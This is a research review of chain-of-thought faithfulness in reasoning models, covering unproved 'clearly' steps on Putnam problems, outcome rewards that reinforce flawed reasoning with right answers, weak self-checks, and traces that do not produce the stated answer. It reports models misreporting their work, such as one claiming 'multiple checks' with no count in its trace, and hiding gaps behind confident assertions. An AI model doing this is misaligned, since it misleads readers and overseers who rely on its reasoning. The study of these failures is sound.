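Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such jumps in larger models. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers, such as yes-or-no questions. They tested a reasoning model and an ordinary model from each of three developers.

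Arcuschin and colleagues excluded every response with a wrong answer. A language model then identified the steps that the stated argument depended on, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions included whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, whether it made the answer easier to reach, and whether the response ever admitted the problem. If all eight answers matched the pattern for what the researchers call an "unfaithful illogical shortcut", a person reviewed the response to confirm it.

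| Developer | Ordinary model | Correct responses with a shortcut | Reasoning model | Correct responses with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 5 of 114 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 79 | DeepSeek R1 | 2 of 172 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B | 10 of 51 | QwQ 32B Preview | 1 of 105 |

Arcuschin and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds. When they repeated the procedure with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 26 of the 114 correct responses by Claude with thinking and 17 of the 172 by DeepSeek R1. No one appears to have reviewed the flagged responses by hand, so these counts may be too high.

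One shortcut by the ordinary version of Claude is a typical unverified assertion. The problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n.$$

The model found a solution for n = 1. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which would need c² = 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the response contains no examination beyond that one failed attempt.

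The claim is true and has a short proof. Any solution with n ≥ 2 can be reduced to one in which a, b and c have no common factor. For n = 2, the equation implies that 2a² and c² leave the same remainder on division by 3, which is possible only if 3 divides both a and c. Then 9 divides 3b², so 3 also divides b, a contradiction. For n ≥ 3, b must be even because the other two terms are even. Then 2aⁿ is a difference of two multiples of 4, so a is even too. This makes the left side a multiple of 8, so c is also even, and all three numbers share a factor of 2, a contradiction. The two cases need different arguments, and a failed attempt at n = 2 doesn't support the claim in either case.

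This problem comes from the 2024 Putnam exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Arcuschin and colleagues used ten problems from that exam to test whether memorised answers cause the shortcuts. They confirmed shortcuts in 14 of the 91 correct solutions by the ordinary version of Claude (15%), close to the 19% on the older problems. Some answers could still have leaked into the training data, but a model evidently doesn't need to recall an answer to take a shortcut. In the example, anyone who solves n = 1 and fails at n = 2 might guess the right answer.

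The researchers also suggest that the strongest models know the steps are illogical. Their evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when judging its own responses in a separate conversation, marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 responses with a confirmed shortcut. But it did the same in 40 of the 56 correct responses without a confirmed shortcut, so the result for the 13 is weak evidence.

Arcuschin and colleagues expect shortcuts to persist by default, because current training rewards neither correct intermediate steps nor openly admitting that a step is missing. But in all three pairs of models they tested, the reasoning model took shortcuts less often than the ordinary one. Outcome rewards therefore seem to leave some shortcuts in place rather than create them, and the shortcuts probably originated in earlier training.

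### Imitation of human proofs

A model learns to write from human text before any reinforcement learning, and human proofs leave out many steps. Textbook authors write "clearly" when they think the reader can fill in a step, and in published mathematics the claim that follows is usually true. The author has normally checked the claim but left the check out. A model trained to predict such text could learn to write "clearly" followed by a claim without learning to check it.

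The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Arcuschin and colleagues found shortcuts in the ordinary models, which they treat as having had no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a base model, which has only been pretrained, often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. Both findings suggest that the habit exists before models are trained with outcome rewards. Neither shows that it comes from the steps that human authors skip, since a model might also leave a gap because it can't find an argument and still has to write something. A direct test would train two models on the same proofs, with the skipped steps filled in for only one of them, and compare how often each leaves gaps.

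Imitation of human text also doesn't explain which steps models leave unproved. Human authors mostly skip the easy steps. An and colleagues saw the reverse in research-level proofs by models, which spelled out routine lemmas and dismissed the hard step with "clearly". Models may well have learned the wording from human text, but where they use it in place of a proof seems to depend on what they are unable to prove.

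### The case for outcome rewards

Wen and colleagues argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning as well as answers. They were responding to a puzzling result about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K responses to a problem has the right answer. A trained model has a higher Pass@K than its base model when K is small, but the base model often catches up when K is large. Some researchers concluded that a model learns no new reasoning from training and only becomes quicker to find solutions it could already reach.

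Wen and colleagues object that a base model with hundreds of attempts will often hit the right answer through bad reasoning. They propose a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts a response as a success only if its trace is logically accurate and complete and its answer is right. Suppose that a model has written G responses to a problem, that C of them have the right answer, and that D of those C also have a correct trace. Then

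$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

Each fraction is the probability that K responses drawn from the G include no success. If four of ten responses have the right answer but only one of those four also has a correct trace, Pass@3 is 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%.

They applied both metrics to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with outcome rewards. Under Pass@K the base model caught up, as in earlier work. Under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Training did not improve performance on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, perhaps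 because the training problems were all mathematical and had integer answers.

These results depend on the judge, an eight-billion-parameter model that checked each trace several times. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes but can't catch a kind of gap that the judge always overlooks. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some of its verdicts on the hardest problems and found it reasonably reliable.

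They support the result with a theorem about GRPO. For a given problem, let p be the share of responses with a correct trace. Let α be the probability that a response with a correct trace has the right answer, and β the same probability for a response with a flawed trace. The mean reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. In a large group, the average advantage is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for correct traces and } \ -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for flawed ones.}$$

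If α is greater than β, training reinforces correct traces on average and discourages flawed ones, even though the program that assigns the rewards doesn't check the traces. Wen and colleagues call the assumption that α exceeds β "logical coherence". They admit that it can fail, because a model may have learned wrong biases in pretraining that happen to lead to the right answer.

The assumption is plausible even for problems that invite shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which the ordinary version of Claude had used a confirmed shortcut and generated two new responses to each. Of the 17 new responses that contained a shortcut, 5 had the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without one.

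### How both results can be true

The counts from Xie and colleagues are the strongest evidence that outcome rewards reinforce bad steps, and yet they fit the assumption behind the theorem. Among the 212 solutions in which every step was right, 194 had the right answer, so α is about 0.92. Among the 785 with at least one wrong step, 194 had the right answer, so β is about 0.25. If all 997 solutions belonged to one group, those without a wrong step would have an average advantage of +1.08 and the flawed ones an average of −0.29. (This is only a rough check, because the solutions are to different problems, and easy problems raise the chance of right steps and right answers alike.)

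The theorem, however, applies to the average flawed trace, while the 18.2% figure covers flawed solutions that reached the right answer. In the same imaginary group, each of those 194 flawed solutions would have an advantage of +1.25, the same as a flawless solution with the right answer. Training discourages flawed reasoning to the extent that it leads to wrong answers, but reinforces it when the answer is right.

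Wen and colleagues go further and conclude that the share of correct traces rises steadily during training. That doesn't follow for every problem. Suppose a model writes ten responses. Five attempt a derivation, of which three succeed and two reach a wrong answer because of an error. The other five state an answer from memory, and four of them are right. The mean reward is 0.7, so a right answer has an advantage of about +0.65 and a wrong one about −1.53. The average advantage is +0.65 for the three correct traces and −0.28 for the seven flawed ones, as the theorem requires. But it is −0.22 for the five attempted derivations and +0.22 for the five recalled answers.

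A model can't simply choose to derive the answer without slips, but it can become more likely to attempt a derivation or to state an answer from memory. In this example the rewards favour memory, so the share of correct traces will fall unless training also makes slips rarer. On a problem where derivations succeed more often than recall, the rewards favour derivations, which may be why the improvement that Wen and colleagues measured was clearest on hard, recent problems.

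The formula for the advantage also implies that some gaps will survive long training. Once every response in a group has the right answer, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so training on that group does not favour the responses with a complete argument. Wen and colleagues saw something close to this when they repeated the training of the 32B model. Among right answers, the share with a correct trace rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, most answers were right on questions that the base model could already answer at least once in 64 attempts, while the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the responses. On harder questions, too, the share of right answers grew faster than the share of those answers that had a correct trace.

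## Why models' checks of their own work miss them

Reasoning models often check their own work, and a thorough check could catch many of the gaps that outcome rewards leave in place. A check usually begins in the trace with a phrase such as "wait" or "let me double-check". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a recheck, which tests a result already in the trace, from a rethink, in which the model changes its approach. In a recheck, the model may redo a calculation, try a particular case, compare a result with the problem's conditions, or test whether a value is the largest or smallest possible.

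### What a check would have to do

Rechecking a claim can show that it is false, but a claim asserted without proof stays unproven until the model gives an argument for it. A model that has claimed that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n might test n = 10 and get 151, which is prime, although the claim fails at n = 40. Even when a claim is true, such as that at most 16 kings fit on a chessboard without attacking each other, trying a few arrangements of 17 doesn't prove it. The model has to notice that an argument is missing and then find one, such as dividing the board into sixteen 2×2 blocks, each of which can hold only one king.

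A model can also redo a calculation without checking the doubtful step. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes part of a trace about placing three maths books and five English books on a shelf. The books are all different, and those of each subject must stay together. After a "let me double-check", the model writes that the block of maths books can start in six positions, multiplies 6 × 3! × 5! to get 4,320, and adds "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is right, but the model didn't check whether all six positions are allowed. Four of them split up the English books, so the right count is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

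To find gaps, a check must require each step to be justified as well as true. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric that gives a proof 1 point only if it is complete and clearly justifies every step. A proof with sound overall logic but omitted details or minor errors gets 0.5 points, and one with a critical gap gets 0.

### How often checks change anything

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens after a model reaches its first answer. The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marks they checked. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers.

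More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These shares make checking look worse than it is, because a check on a right answer has nothing to correct. A fairer measure is how often a right answer follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on traces from Qwen3-8B and found that after a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time. Training on more traces containing successful corrections did not improve this rate.

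Checks do correct some wrong answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found a candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. It fell 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and 3.0 points on the easier MATH-500.

The study also provides little direct evidence about gaps, since it compares answers and not arguments. If a model guesses 16 for the kings problem, then finds the block argument and repeats 16, the reflection counts as merely confirming the answer, even though the model has closed the gap.

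Long and colleagues also studied checks on intermediate results, using GPT-5 to label each step in traces from four open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. A step counted as reflective only if the model explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised its own reasoning. Such steps often approached or exceeded a third of all steps. Their share was highest on MATH-500, which the researchers describe as the easiest of the four benchmarks, so models do not save their checking for hard problems. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in the number of candidate answers.

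In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up roughly 40% to 58% of reflective steps, and the model found no error in 85% to 95% of them. The other 5% to 15% is larger than the share of corrections that Kang and colleagues found, which suggests that models fix more mistakes while working toward an answer than after reaching one.

Liu and colleagues call a check that only endorses what came before a "self-affirmation reflection". They found that models begin these checks with less confidence than other reflections. The model gives "wait" a fairly low probability at these points, and on another run it may continue the solution instead. When the researchers blocked "wait" wherever its probability was low, outputs became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Many checks therefore seem to start because the model could continue in either of two ways, rather than because it has detected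 a problem.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found still less correction in the checks that follow a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. Most checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning, so a gap in that reasoning would have appeared again.

### When checking helps

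Checking can still raise accuracy if the model makes few enough mistakes in judging its own steps. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified form of reasoning. Each new step has a fixed probability of being right if the earlier steps were right. The model then accepts the step or rejects it and tries again. It rejects a right step with probability e₋ and accepts a wrong one with probability e₊. With unlimited attempts, checking raises accuracy if e₋ + e₊ is less than 1 and lowers it if the sum is greater than 1.

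The condition follows from the probability that an accepted step is right, which is

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}.$$

This is greater than μ exactly when 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊, that is, when the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones. Even a poor check meets this condition, but it may help very little. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 700 are correct, and that its check rejects 10% of the correct ones:

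| Share of wrong claims accepted | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims accepted | Accepted claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 | 270 | 70% |
| 80% | 630 | 240 | 72% |
| 20% | 630 | 60 | 91% |

A check that accepts 80% of wrong claims improves on no check by only two percentage points. A check that treats correct claims the same way but accepts only 20% of wrong ones improves on no check by 21 points. The value of a self-check therefore depends heavily on how often the model approves its own mistakes.

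*ReFlect* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 76% to 98% for nine kinds of check, tested on 300 problems with models of about 70 billion parameters. The paper's definition leaves unclear whether these rates are shares of wrong answers. If they are, the checks would be as poor as the worst in the table, or worse.

The theorem assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a model that can't prove a lemma will probably leave the same gap each time, and Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter when a failed attempt means later ones are less likely to succeed. The theorem also classifies steps only as right or wrong, so a check that accepts true claims without proof could have very low error rates by that standard and still never lead the model to fill a gap.

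Outcome rewards may even make checks more lenient. Yu and colleagues trained tiny models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. In multiplication, reinforcement learning made the models reject fewer right steps (lower e₋) but accept more wrong ones (higher e₊). The researchers attribute this to rejections using up a limited budget of steps. In the example above, the check that accepts 80% of wrong claims needs about 1.15 attempts for each accepted claim, and the better check needs about 1.45. Yu and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how far their findings apply to language models.

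### Why a model approves its own mistakes

A model that found a wrong argument plausible while writing it is likely to find it plausible again when checking it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Each model judged answers from itself, from related models and from unrelated ones. As in the table above, the benefit of checking was measured as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share of all answers that were right. It was smallest when models judged their own answers. Models that solved more problems also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but not a larger share of unrelated models' wrong answers. This is one reason to have a separate model do the checking.

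The benefit may also be small because some models already check their answers while solving a problem, which leaves fewer easy mistakes for a further check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates a model's ability to correct an error from its tendency to do so. Tsui planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. Across 14 open non-reasoning models, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own response. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this difference. The models evidently could correct many of the planted errors but did not do so without that prompt.

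That explains less about the errors that models make themselves. When Tsui attributed to a user errors that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. Reasoning models also write "wait" without prompting, so failing to start checking can't be their main problem.

A gap in the reasoning counts as a flaw in a proof. When Shao and colleagues asked their model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. They then made accurate self-assessment worth 24% of the reward, so a model that wrote a worthless proof could receive up to 0.24 out of 1 for rating it worthless and nothing for rating it perfect.

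After this training, the verifier scored the proofs the model rated highest well above the model's average proof. When the model could not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) likewise reports that small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being explicitly trained to do so. Models therefore check their own work poorly at least partly because of what developers reward.

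### Telling a model what to look for

Instructions are an easier remedy than training. Guo and colleagues, who sorted failed proofs into ten types, tried three prompts on their 200 problems. In the first, they told the model to review its proof step by step after writing it, to catch violations of logic. In the second, they told it to reason rigorously and prove any non-trivial theorem it used, to prevent vague arguments and incomplete proofs. The third combined the two. The table gives the share of problems that each model proved.

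| Prompt | Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 24.5% | 21.0% | 37.0% |
| Review each step | 24.0% | 24.5% | 36.0% |
| Reason rigorously and prove theorems | 28.0% | 20.5% | 32.5% |
| Both | 29.0% | 23.5% | 37.5% |

The combined prompt helped all three models, but DeepSeek-R1 gained only one problem. The largest changes in the table, up or down, are nine problems. Each model attempted each problem only once, so chance could account for much of these changes. Guo and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored with the best prompt for each school level, chosen after seeing the results. Even with this generous method, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 42%.

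The prompts were based on the idea that many failures are oversights or faults of presentation, which a model could fix if reminded. The prompt about rigour tests this idea most directly, and two of the three models did slightly or clearly worse with it. It should have had an advantage because the judge tended to mark down proofs that relied on unfamiliar theorems. The most likely explanation is that a general warning about vague arguments does not show the model which step is vague or give it the missing proof. Guo and colleagues conclude that models need better domain knowledge and formal verification.

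### Recovery through doubt

Models recover much better when something has visibly gone wrong in a trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the traces of nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters by inserting random characters, encyclopedia text, faulty reasoning or invented mathematical facts, among other things. They then let each model continue eight times. In most settings, the models still answered nearly all problems correctly in at least five of the eight continuations.

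In one problem, the model had to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the unverified assertion that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the condition in the problem.

Normally, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share became much higher right after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was also slightly higher in continuations that ended in a right answer.

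Paraphrasing the trace, by contrast, cut the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7% and caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although the content was meant to stay the same. A confident style may therefore make a model less likely to question what it has written, including claims introduced with "clearly".

Such recoveries are easier than finding a gap in one's own argument. The invented fact about two-digit numbers contradicted the problem, and another model had written it. The researchers also used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so each model could recover by returning to a solution it was able to produce. A model can't do this for a claim it never had an argument for.

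Models also correct some errors without outside interference. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, used language models to map how the steps in 1,260 traces depend on one another. Checks in the middle of the reasoning were about three times as common as checks of a final answer, at 19.1 and 6.1 per trace. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, a judge model found 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements to be correct. (The 64% also means that many of the steps the models overturned were logically correct.)

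In mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that reasoning models approved in their own work were correct, compared with 45.6% of those they criticised. Criticism is therefore a useful warning, but more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these measurements come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The main exceptions, all from 2025, are DeepSeek-R1, which has more than 600 billion, and a few commercial models. Tsui found a relative loss of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, smaller than the average for the open models, but researchers cannot plant text in the responses of most commercial models.

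Researchers outside the companies can't repeat the counts on the frontier models of 2026, because the developers keep the raw traces private. Finished proofs, such as the one in which GPT-5.5 relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern", show that some gaps remain after whatever checks those models make. But a proof alone doesn't show whether the model checked a step with a gap and approved it or never checked it.

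Frontier models can also produce long arguments without a fatal gap, such as the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, but OpenAI's prompt for that proof included instructions for checking the work.

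## What an unverified assertion does to the reliability of an answer

How much damage a gap does depends on how the answer uses the claim. The worst case is an argument that needs all of its steps. If each of n steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are right with probability pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows:

| Number of steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
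| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% |

For a 20-step argument to be right throughout 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

A few unverified assertions can account for nearly all of the risk that a chain of thought contains an error. Suppose a chain has 17 fully justified steps, each right with probability 99.9%, and three unverified assertions, each right with probability 80%. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³, or about 50%. Making the 17 justified steps perfect would raise this only to 51%, while proving the three assertions to the same standard as the other steps would raise it to 98%.

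### Steps that fail together

The steps of an argument are rarely independent. If they all rest on the same reading of the problem, for example, they may all be right or all be wrong. If each of n steps is right with probability p, then however the steps depend on each other, the probability that all of them are right is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that number is negative. With 20 steps and p = 0.99, the range is 80% to 99%, and assuming independence gives about 82%, near the bottom. With 20 steps and p = 0.95, the range is 0% to 95%, so knowing p alone barely narrows the probability.

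Errors can be far from independent, as they were in the solutions that Xie and colleagues divided into steps. About 62% of all the steps were right, and the average solution had 5.2 steps. If errors were independent, roughly 8% of solutions of that length would have no wrong step, but 212 of the 997 solutions (21%) had none. Wrong steps cluster in the same solutions because some problems are harder than others, and because an early mistake can lead to errors in the steps that build on it.

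The formula pⁿ remains exact if p is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, and if p is the same at every step. The second condition is doubtful for models, which tend to leave gaps at the hardest step of a proof.

### When a wrong claim does no harm

About a quarter of the solutions with a wrong step in Xie and colleagues' study still ended in the right answer. A wrong claim is harmless if someone can check the answer directly. If a model solves x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 by muddled reasoning and arrives at x = 14, the reader can substitute 14 for x and get 14/35 = 2/5. Similarly, a reader can check a proposed colouring of a graph edge by edge without knowing how the model found it.

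However, the check must cover the whole claim. A diagram of 16 kings on a chessboard confirms that 16 fit, but not that 16 is the maximum. If the model has written "clearly no arrangement does better", that part of the answer depends entirely on the unverified assertion.

A wrong claim is also harmless if nothing depends on it. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) measured how common such claims are in the traces of three open models: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. They used language models to turn each trace into a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links run from premises to conclusions. A program then compared the claims with the puzzle's rules and solution. For a puzzle called Tents, they compared 35 traces that led to a correct solution with 10 that did not:

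| Average per trace | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims that were right | 90% | 78% |
| Claims that belonged to the solution or fed into it | 43% | 33% |
| Position of the first wrong claim (0 = start of the graph, 1 = deepest point) | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Even in the solved puzzles, about a tenth of the checkable claims were wrong, and more than half of all claims played no part in the solution. The share that did play a part, 43%, may be somewhat too low. When the researchers checked 200 of the extracted inferences by hand, they found faults in 49, usually a missing premise, which can make a useful claim look unused. The sample of failures is also small and comes from one type of puzzle.

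Traces contain many abandoned attempts, so the number of wrong claims in a trace is weak evidence about whether its answer is right. A reader has to find out which claims the answer depends on. A write-up usually leaves out the abandoned attempts, so the answer should depend on a larger share of its claims, and an unverified claim there is more likely to matter.

### Right answers with unsound reasoning

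An answer that depends on a wrong step can also be right by luck. Mang and colleagues give an example in which each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model they had trained with an outcome reward treated each of the three parts as a whole round, so it undid only six parts, or two rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), is correct because every two rounds return the point to where it was, but the model never mentioned this. If the first reflection were in the y-axis instead, each round would raise the point by 2. The right answer would then be (−7, −13), and the model's method would give (−7, −5).

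Scores based on final answers count this solution as a success. Mang and colleagues measure the difference with two metrics. Standard Pass@N is the same as Pass@K. Verified Pass@N counts a solution only if its answer is correct and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges its reasoning sound. The CoT-Pass@K metric of Wen and colleagues also requires sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model, which has four billion parameters, had a Verified Pass@1024 of 26.7%. The gap between the two metrics was 31.2 percentage points, which implies a standard Pass@1024 of about 58%.

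Wen and colleagues pointed out that lucky answers inflate the standard metric when N, the number of attempts, is large. A model with a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by luck on each attempt has a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts, and is almost certain to in 1,024. The verified metric levelled off at around N = 64, which suggests that most of the standard metric's later gains came from lucky answers. Training that also rewards the reasoning narrows but does not close the gap.

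On 859 solutions that people also graded, the judge rejected 93 of the 555 that people considered sound and accepted 9 of the 304 they considered unsound. Its strictness makes the verified figure too low. The few unsound solutions it accepts push the figure up, especially at large N, because one accepted solution is enough for a problem to count as solved.

Human graders found 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 graded solutions unsound, or 38%. When the researchers combined these with solutions from a second model, trained to reason more carefully, the unsound share was 14% on MATH-500 and 53% on the much harder OlympiadBench. So roughly half of a small model's right answers to hard problems came with a faulty argument.

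### Larger models on selected questions

The 32 questions on which Mang and colleagues tested four larger models show how much a score can hide. The counts of false positives become more informative next to the number of right answers:

| Model | Right answers | Right but unsound | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) | 15 |
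| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) | 13 |

By right answers alone, the four models are nearly level. By sound solutions, GPT-5 did almost twice as well as o4-mini.

Selecting questions by the small model's false positives favours those whose answers are easier to find than to justify, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary use. The models were the versions available in September 2025, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was a June version, and all four are now old. Each model answered each question once, so chance could explain the differences between adjacent models in the table. The human graders noted that o4-mini often shortened or cut off its reasoning, so some of its 12 false positives may reflect arguments that it left out of the response.

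One question concerns a triangular array of numbers in which each row begins and ends with 1 and every other entry is one more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2,023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 found by enumeration that the last digit for row 21 matches the one for row 1, and declared without proof that the last digits repeat.

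The last digits do repeat every 20 rows, but one match doesn't establish that. The sums of rows 2 and 4 both end in 2, for example, but the sums of rows 3 and 5 are 5 and 27. The missing step is that the sum of row n is twice the previous sum plus n − 2, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of the previous sum and of n. Adding 20 to n doesn't change its last digit, so once the last digits match for rows 1 and 21, they also match for rows 2 and 22, and so on. The sum of row 2,023 therefore has the same last digit as the sum of row 3, which is 5.

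Another question places four corners of two rectangles on one line. All four models failed to account for the different orders in which the corners could lie on it. Because they shared this gap, their agreement on the answer would have been weak evidence that the argument was complete.

### Answers that the trace does not yield

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested models on counting, a task in which the trace should be easy to follow. They showed models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on left the median capacity unchanged.

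To find out why, Dai and Fan retrieved stored traces and classified, with the help of a language model, all 697 that had led to a wrong count. In 434 of these (62%), the number that the model returned could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces described a method without applying it, some contradicted the answer, and others broke off early. Separately, the researchers assigned each wrong trace to one kind of failure:

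| Failure | Traces | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The model counts its own output instead of the prompt | 247 | It writes a numbered list and stops at a round number |
| The model never settles on a count or never delivers it | 195 | It recounts until it runs out of tokens |
| A genuine attempt to count goes wrong | 151 | It correctly adds one to the number of commas, but never counted the commas |
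| The answer has no connection to the trace | 104 | It names a number first and then "confirms" it |

Of 80 correct counts of rows longer than the model's capacity, 30 also came with no actual enumeration. One model stopped tallying at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Another model, given 37 items, incorrectly answered 36 and reported that it had performed "multiple checks", though its trace contained no count.

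The sentence about multiple checks is worse for a reader than no sentence, because it looks like evidence and isn't. The 62% should not be applied to proofs. Dai and Fan point out that counting identical items is unusually hard in writing, because a note such as "that makes 40" can't be tied to a particular item. A model with a counting capacity of 89 could follow a chain of about 300 links when each link had its own name. The sample also consists of failures, and some providers release only a summary of the trace, which may omit steps the model wrote.

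### Whether the content of a trace matters

If a trace can fail to lead to the answer that follows it, the answer may not come from the trace's text. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to reasoning models in general. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University is the most sceptical.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze. Some were trained to write a trace before the path, in the format of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists the cells that the algorithm adds to its search and those it has finished with, so a program can replay it and detect any illegal operation. On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, and one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%. The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze in the training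 data came with the trace of a different one. A model trained on this data solved 83.3%. On mazes with loops, the model trained with shuffled traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the one trained with correct traces.

The traces clearly helped, and they could do so without containing any information about the maze being solved. This doesn't show that a model trained on correct traces ignores their content, because the two models may have learned to solve mazes in different ways. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues found broadly similar results when they fine-tuned the larger, pretrained Qwen3-8B.

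They also found that models trained on correct traces sometimes reached a valid path after an invalid trace. On mazes with loops, the trace was valid for 81.1% of the solved mazes. Further training with an outcome reward raised the share of these mazes solved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of solved mazes with valid traces fell to 43.4%. An outcome reward can thus improve answers while the written reasoning gets worse, although among solved mazes without loops the share with valid traces stayed at about 98%. The validity test is strict, since a single illegal operation fails a trace thousands of tokens long.

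In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from such findings that people should stop treating traces as records of thinking. They say readers can't assume that a trace means what it seems to mean, or that it leads to the solution by logical steps. They accept that intermediate tokens improve performance, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared traces to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the particular words hardly matter.

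### How much individual steps affect the answer

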